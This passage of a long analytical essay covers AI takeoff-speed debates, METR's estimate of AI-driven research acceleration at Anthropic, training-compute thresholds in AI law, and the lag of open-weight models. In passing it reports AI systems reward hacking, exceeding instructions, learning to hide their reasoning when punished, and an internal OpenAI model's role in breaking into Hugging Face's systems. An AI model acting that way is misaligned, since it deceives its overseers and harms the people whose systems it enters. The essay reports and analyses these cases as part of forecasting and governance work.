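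Gwern's arguments apply here too. A scientist learns a great deal by choosing experiments, and a system that only recommends them may learn more slowly than an agent that runs them. Bengio's plan can work despite some loss of speed if the Scientist AI's main job is to guard agents. But companies would have to accept its refusals even when a competitor's agent had no guard, so the plan probably needs a legal requirement or an agreement among developers. The Scientist AI's owners would also have to control who could run it, because the same hundred lines of code that turn a language model into an agent would do the same to a Scientist AI.

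## 2008–2026: Would AI arrive in a sudden jump from one project?

Bengio's Scientist AI would need a lot of testing on ordinary agents before anyone could trust it to guard a dangerous one. Many early writers on AI safety doubted there would be time for this, because they thought AI might go from unimpressive to overwhelming within weeks or even hours, inside one little-known project. Researchers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI "takeoff", and they have argued about its speed for almost two decades.

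### Hanson's tool company

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in a series of blog posts, which MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff, in which a self-improving AI soon far surpasses everyone else.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its tools are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep every improvement to itself until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help to improve other tools, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

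Hanson also had a real example in Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in San Francisco. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved them, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

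Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world, so a takeover by something that improves quickly was possible. He thought Engelbart had failed because too little of the team's output fed back into its ability to produce more. He argued that inventing a better mouse didn't improve the team's brains, but an AI could redesign the part of itself that does the designing.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much further progress each improvement would make possible. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements worth *k* times as much. One unit of progress then produces 1 + *k* + *k*² + … units in total, which is 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is below one. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is one or more, progress continues until something else stops it. Hanson in effect thought *k* was well below one for any single team, since most of what the team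 needed would come from outside. Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could push *k* above one.

Hanson also said that one competitor's lead is likely to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if competitors buy from each other or can copy what they see. The gains from farming and industry had spread fairly widely, which he attributed mainly to leaks of information. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution, over decades or centuries, in which each invention helps people make the next.

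### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In February 2018 Paul Christiano made a different case for gradual takeoff in his essay "Takeoff speeds". Unlike Hanson, he accepted that general AI would be an enormous event. But he argued that before anyone built an incredibly capable AI, somebody would probably have built a slightly worse one, which would already be changing the world. He thought the same applied to self-improvement, since an AI that was mediocre at AI research should come before one that was great at it.

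This argument depends on competition. If many well-funded teams are looking for improvements, they will take the easy ones as they appear, leaving no huge, easy gain for one team to find by itself.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample was human evolution. A human brain is a scaled-up and modestly altered ape brain, yet only humans went to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't selected apes for their ability to make technology, so it didn't reward useful partial steps, whereas AI companies are trying to build useful machines and would notice one that half worked.

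Christiano also gave a testable definition, under which takeoff would be slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has lately needed more than 20 years to double.

### How AI approached human level

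The debate combined two questions that need separate answers: how AI would approach human level, and how fast it would improve from there.

AI has advanced gradually by the standards of 2008. METR's time horizons lengthened with one model after another, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the agents of November 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's first update of 2026, estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The post expected a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, but METR's November estimate still implies growth of about tenfold a year. This is very fast, but people outside the companies could watch it happen.

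It also happened at several companies. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. People also used these systems widely long before they could do everything a person can. ChatGPT grew faster than any earlier product. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and a statement by Google's parent company that AI generated half of Google's new code.

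So the prediction of a sudden jump from one project was wrong. Christiano's view held up better than Hanson's, which was that the revolution would be much slower. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had argued to Hanson. That counts against Hanson too, but while capable AI came surprisingly soon and took surprisingly little insight, it didn't come from one hidden project.

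The question is largely but not completely settled, because world output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so Christiano's test has not been met. If AI takes over AI research next year and the economy then goes almost directly from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, Christiano will have been wrong by his own definition, however gradual the years before were.

Outsiders may also see less of AI's gradual progress in future. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could make a case for one sudden step, at the model called Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. Including the company's unreleased models shows a steady acceleration instead. If a company kept its best models private for longer, outsiders could therefore see a sudden jump even though progress inside the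 company was gradual.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

What happens next depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. To find out, METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

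The measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

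METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. People were still essential because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

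Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. The published benchmark scores support the claim of a speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI with most of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. METR still got a much better look inside the company than outsiders usually get.

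### What a doubling would require

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what such a speed-up would mean for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose half of the old progress came from larger training runs and half from better methods. Training runs aren't growing any faster than before, so for total progress to double, methods have to improve three times as fast. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra first gave a range of four to nine times, then raised the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally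 reported a gain of about twelve times.

The answer is very sensitive to the benchmark estimate. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation shows that only about three times the labour is needed, before any allowance for harder ideas.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had recently called even a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred a gain of more than twofold from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but others at METR disagreed. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

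The November assessment moved many forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI, for a pace about 1.7 times the old one. They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario their group had published in 2025. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the earliest in the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

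### Google's different answer

A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found a much smaller effect at Google, with no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

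Then, on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. By this he meant AI helping people to design, train and debug its successors. The two statements could both be true, because if ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace. It is also possible that the situation changed in the seven weeks between the statements, or that Kavukcuoglu overstated how much his own products had contributed.

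Google's record is harder to reconcile with the most dramatic reading of Anthropic's. If Anthropic had advanced at twice its old speed for a year while Google advanced at its usual speed, the gap between them should have widened. Instead, Gemini 4 Argon came closer to the frontier than any Google model since February and tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. Google attributed Argon's strong score to more compute and investment, which may be the whole explanation. The public index also excludes Anthropic's unreleased models. Even so, I put more weight on METR's lower estimates than Cotra does.

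A year of doubled speed also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Ten years' worth of progress at the old rate will take five years if the pace stays doubled, but two and a half if it doubles again each year. In the 2008 debate's terms, nobody yet knows whether *k* is above or below one when AI does much of the research.

Chan and colleagues think that a shortage of compute for experiments and the practical difficulty of fitting AI into research teams could each dampen the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. Chan and colleagues want companies to track details such as how researchers spend their time and how compute is used. Several years of such records from more than one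 company would help a lot in answering the question.

Takeoff could also be fast without any self-improvement. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a Google DeepMind paper by Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and others on what might follow human-level AI. If a company could run 1,000 copies of a human-level system and ten times as many each year after that, it would have 100 million after five years. The paper argues that so many copies, thinking quickly and sharing what they learn, would amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy got smarter. It also discusses six obstacles that could slow this down.

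### Plans that needed a jump

The oldest plan was for one careful team to build the first powerful AI and use it decisively, for example to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The plan fit naturally with the idea of seed AI. It needed a sudden jump because a small team could succeed only if its system became far stronger than everyone else's before they could react. Several companies are now close together, so the first system to reach any given level of capability will have rivals almost as capable, and a nonprofit with a few million dollars a year won't own it.

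The case for secrecy depended on a similar belief, that general AI needed only a few crucial insights. A safety group that found one would have good reason to hide it, which is partly why MIRI kept most of its 2017 research programme private. The leading companies instead relied on large amounts of money and chips, and never needed MIRI's insights. Secrecy may still slow rivals who already have the chips, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, but it also now hides from the public how fast takeoff is going.

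Some researchers also planned for having only one attempt at alignment. If the first general AI would become superintelligent within days, its makers had to get alignment right from theory alone, which was a strong argument for work on agent foundations. Since then, people have seen reward hacking in weaker models, and agents that exceed their instructions, while the damage was still limited.

MIRI replies that the decisive attempt still comes later. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. A method that works on weaker systems may fail once a system can escape correction. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump, because AI that improves gradually can still reach the point where a failure is irreversible.

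Christiano agreed that there may be no second chance after a catastrophic failure, but said that people can learn about alignment beforehand. He seems right, since researchers have already learned from small failures. For example, they found that punishing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide its reasoning. But nobody can show in advance that such lessons will carry over to a system much more capable than any studied so far.

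The value of those lessons also depends on the unsettled question. If a new kind of failure would normally appear two years before a model that could make it catastrophic, researchers have two years to find a remedy. If progress is twice as fast, they have one year, and if it is ten times as fast, they have less than three months. AI could also speed up safety research, but Chan and colleagues point out that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

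### Using up the overhang

Other people agreed that sudden jumps were dangerous but concluded that AI should advance sooner. They were worried about compute overhang, which is unused hardware that developers could suddenly turn to AI. If AI research paused while chips kept getting cheaper, whoever resumed it could scale up enormously in a few months. Building AI early would use up the spare hardware, so later progress would have to wait for new chips.

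OpenAI adopted a version of this in February 2023. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. He expected shorter timelines to make takeoff slower, partly because the compute overhang would be smaller.

Christiano made two related arguments that year, which Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*. He argued that neglecting language-model agents would leave "dry tinder", easy gains that people would grab all at once when investment rose, and he thought that investing more at the time would significantly slow progress later. He also considered a world where training a transformative AI cost $10 billion significantly better than one where it cost $1 billion, since low initial spending leaves more room for a sudden increase.

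Both versions held only if the supply of hardware was fairly independent of AI. Suppose the stock of suitable chips grows by 30% a year without AI companies and doubles each year with them. After a five-year pause, there would be 3.7 times as many chips, and developers could suddenly start using them. After five years of racing, there would be no idle chips to cause a jump, but 32 times as many would be in use, almost nine times the number available after a pause.

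The second case is closer to what happened. According to figures Ngo cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies' capital spending exceeded the world's investment in oil and gas production. Altman himself was not treating the supply as fixed. A year after his essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production.

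Ngo's deeper complaint is that people in AI safety argued for speeding up whichever input they worked on, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that some other input would keep progress slow. Once they had applied this reasoning to every input, none was left to slow progress. He adds that many of them now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that it doesn't need more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but if they are right, using up spare hardware early did nothing to prevent the jump and helped bring it closer.

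He also calls the overhang argument unfalsifiable, because its supporters can always imagine a history that went worse. Its conclusion is unfalsifiable, but the argument depends on the assumption that AI spending wouldn't affect chip supply, which could be tested and turned out to be false. Christiano's forecast of slower progress later has also done badly so far, because time horizons are now growing much faster than they did before 2024. A defender can say that they would have grown even faster after a delay, and no observation will settle that.

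The best remaining defence of pushing ahead is that early releases gave people years of experience with weak AI, which they would have missed if everyone had waited and then scaled up at once. That benefit is real, and those who pushed ahead may deserve some of the credit. But it doesn't support the hardware argument, because chips already in use can create an overhang too. Magic's training recipe showed that a better method can match a fiftyfold increase in chips. The more data centres the world has when someone finds such a method, the larger the jump it could cause.

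## 2023–2026: Does training compute show which models are dangerous?

A training recipe that gets the same result with one-fiftieth of the chips is also awkward for lawmakers. The main AI laws single out models for scrutiny partly with a compute threshold, an amount of training arithmetic above which a developer has extra legal duties. This works only if nearly all dangerous models are above the threshold, which was a much safer assumption in 2023 than it is now.

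### Why regulators counted operations

Regulators wanted to hear about a powerful model before its release, but they had no agreed test for danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain why training compute looked like the best substitute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small companies and universities. Evading the threshold is hard too, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

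Most importantly, models trained with more compute tended to be more capable. The scaling laws linked compute to prediction error, and in spring 2023 the most capable model, GPT-4, had used the most training compute of any known model, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

For an ordinary language model the calculation takes one line. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

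6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An A100, a common AI chip of the time, can do at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, according to Heim and Koessler's figures. Training Llama 3.1 in a week would have taken 200,000 A100s running at full speed, which real training runs never reach.

### The three thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, nearly five times GPT-4's total. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

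The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a very large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, went back to a threshold of 10²⁶ and put its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds.

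The European Commission has been able to enforce Europe's threshold only since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

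### Similar compute, better models

By then the link between compute and ability had weakened. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Training compute doesn't explain the speedup. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. That is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so for most of that period a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of the best models.

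Epoch AI's estimates from mid-2025 show how the two lines divided well-known models:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Probably not |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Perhaps |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| o3-mini | Probably under 10²⁵ | Probably not | No |

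Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month. Grok 3 used about 13 times as much training compute but wasn't clearly better.

Several of these figures are rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, with a typical error of a factor of 2.2. In one check, this method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, whose true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the estimate wrongly put the model above the European line. Estimates for GPT-4.5 range from three times GPT-4's compute to nearly ten times. Regulators can avoid this problem by requiring developers to report their own figures. But Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering, which even an exact training figure wouldn't capture.

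### Four ways around the count

A threshold on training compute ignores the compute used to run the finished model (inference compute). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord relies on a rough estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 3 to 10. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, equivalent to between 81 (3⁴) and 10,000 (10⁴) times the pretraining compute. The thousandfold gain in his example is within that range, though existing methods often stop helping after a few tenfold increases.

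Using 10,000 times the usual compute to answer a single question still takes far less compute than training the model. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Ten thousand times that is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what the training took. A company with millions of customers can't afford to do this for every question, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon may need only a few very good answers.

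Reinforcement learning after pretraining is a second way to gain ability without much more training compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep later training at $2 million, and get the same result. This is how GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at programming and search with less training compute.

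In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. This was reasonable at the time but soon became outdated. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it made Grok 4. The EU Act avoids this problem by counting both, but adding them together treats an operation of reinforcement learning as equal to one of pretraining, when the reinforcement learning operation may improve a model's abilities far more.

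The gap is wider when one company modifies another's model. The modifier normally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A company that used an extra 1% of the original compute to teach a downloadable model to reason would be far below that threshold.

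Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. This probably helped keep models such as o3-mini small, and Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total. The larger model may belong to a rival. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each was 1,000 tokens long, training a 100-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold.

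Finally, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on a network that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the 6*ND* formula, training that network on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. In January 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

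Heim and Koessler foresaw this problem but expected it to develop gradually. Even so, gradual changes add up. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 takes only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026.

The largest training runs are growing again, as Epoch AI predicted when GPT-5 came out. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer remarkable, and it will still miss remarkable small ones.

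This leaves the question partly settled. High training compute is still decent evidence that a new model is among the most capable, but low training compute is no longer good evidence that a model is harmless.

### Danger before release

Many AI rules are also based on the assumption that danger begins when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this assumption to ordinary product law, where a product is developed first and sold later, and the harm comes from customers' use.

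A company can use an AI model for a lot of work before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). Kwon and Casper say that companies often use versions internally that don't refuse harmful requests, and may let these versions change code or start training runs.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". A rule that applies only after a model is released would not have covered that model.

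Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Act covers unreleased models. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model "on the market". Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?*, a law firm's guide, concludes that purely internal use is generally outside the Act if the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. But if an unreleased model writes most of the code for a company's next chatbot, a regulator could argue that the model is essential to that chatbot.

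The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this exemption ends once a company starts using the model itself. Pistillo goes through the arguments on both sides and calls the matter "an open question".

The Commission may at least learn early that a model exists, because a developer may have to give notice before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But Kwon and Casper note that the detailed report is due only when the model goes on the market. A company can also delay or avoid a European release, and Ord observes that OpenAI's deep research model was unavailable in the EU.

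California's SB 53 keeps the compute threshold but avoids the release problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and to send the state summaries every three months. This is an improvement, though Kwon and Casper find that the law leaves important terms such as "extensively" undefined and provides no independent check on what companies report. Three months is also a long time if time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, because they would grow by almost 80% between summaries.

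### The first-filter defence

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, warned in July 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood the thresholds' purpose. They want regulators to use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Tests of a model's abilities, rather than compute, would then guide the choice of safeguards. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer spends some time and money on evaluations, and regulators can then lift any precautions that prove unnecessary.

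*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes a similar case but concedes that the filter is imperfect. The Commission accepts this too. It considers training compute the most suitable measure for now and may change its approach as technology develops, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*.

The EU Act has ways to correct the compute threshold's mistakes. A developer whose model is above the threshold can present evidence that it doesn't pose systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and Article 51 lets it revise the threshold. Ord thinks SB 53, as written, would not let California switch to capability-based thresholds.

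This defence works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but less well against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones, because the Commission can't designate a small model until it hears about the model from another source. Ord replies that the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute, and that they also benefit from extra inference.

He is probably right about the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, but probably not about later models with the same ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that it takes less than a year for the leading models' abilities to reach open models that can run on a personal computer. A compute threshold can therefore give regulators an early warning, but they can't use it to identify who will have the ability a year later.

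### Tests, company rules and research compute

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. This would catch small models with dangerous abilities and exempt large models without them. But thorough tests are expensive, and regulators can't run them on every model, so they would still need a cheap way to choose which models to test. They would also have to decide how much inference compute to allow, because a model that fails a task might succeed with a thousand times as much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

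Ord also considers keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference compute. This would cover many reasoning models but complicate the rule, whose simplicity was a large part of its original appeal.

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. A company doing enough advanced AI work would have duties covering everything it builds, including models it never releases. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test. But a small company can also build a capable model. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million in the twelve-month periods they disclosed. A $1 billion spending threshold would have missed both Chinese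 companies.

Their figures also show that a limit on individual training runs would leave out much of AI development. Final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares of actual computing operations may differ from the shares of spending, because chips often sit idle during experiments. Still, a company that had reached a legal limit on its final run could move chips to experiments and look for algorithms that would produce a more capable model within that limit.

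A limit on all research compute would close that gap, but enforcing it would require knowing what a company's chips were doing. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments start by setting up confidential reporting of how companies divide their compute among uses. Those reports would be hard to check. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task, so an inspector who could see only the chips' activity might struggle to tell training from serving customers.

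## 2018–2026: Would a few careful developers hold a long lead?

Limits on compute would matter less if the most careful developer were so far ahead that it could slow down alone and still stay ahead. Many people hoped for this, especially those who doubted that governments would act in time. Their plan needed a responsible company or a friendly country to gain an ordinary lead and use some of it for safety, while the older plans for a single decisive project had needed a sudden jump.

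### Plans to spend a lead

Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival when its models first become seriously dangerous. It can stop improving them for nine months to work on alignment and security, and still be three months ahead. In 2024 some people in AI safety kept this plan in reserve, in case companies' promises to pause didn't work.

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's leaders feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for precautions, and the front-runner would have less reason to hurry if its closest competitor were helping it.

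Others thought about leads between countries. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that it would matter a great deal whether the United States led China by a year or two or by only a month or two. The United States could use part of a longer lead to get safety right, and could offer China terms that neither country would accept in a close race.

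All these plans needed a lead of many months. The leader also had to keep its secrets, because a rival that could steal its model or copy its methods would catch up during the pause. And it had to be willing to stop when being ahead mattered most. OpenAI's promise also depended on there being one clear front-runner that OpenAI trusted.

### DeepSeek

In 2024, people in AI governance commonly thought the United States was about two years ahead of China. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only 130 days earlier. Estimates of the American lead soon fell to between three months and a year.

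A month earlier, in December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 had already come close to GPT-4o, a model seven months older. V3 scored 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and GPT-4o scored 95.5. DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason.

R1 did more damage to these plans than its scores alone would have done, because DeepSeek released the weights and explained most of the method. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage, and had gained about four months by doing so. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reproduced its central result on a small scale. For about $30, Pan used reinforcement learning to train a small model that learned to check its own work in a number game.

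A developer that releases a model's weights also permanently loses whatever lead the model gave it. Anyone can download, modify and run the model, and the developer can't recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

### How long is the lead now?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights came out. All the scores come from one index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

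| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

After an open model is released, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. By December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. R1 was surprising because a Chinese company with restricted access to chips had made it. It wasn't unusually close to the frontier by this measure.

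Other general measures give similar figures. On Epoch AI's capability index, open models were an average of three months behind in October 2025 and have averaged four months behind since January 2026. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from a fit to METR's time horizons.

Some people expected the gap to vanish. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a popular trend line, which reached zero on December 3, although the average over 18 benchmarks was flat at about five months. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on December 3. Mozilla's fit also implied that open models would catch up, in about eleven months, because their time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. But METR now estimates that the leading models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, faster than either rate.

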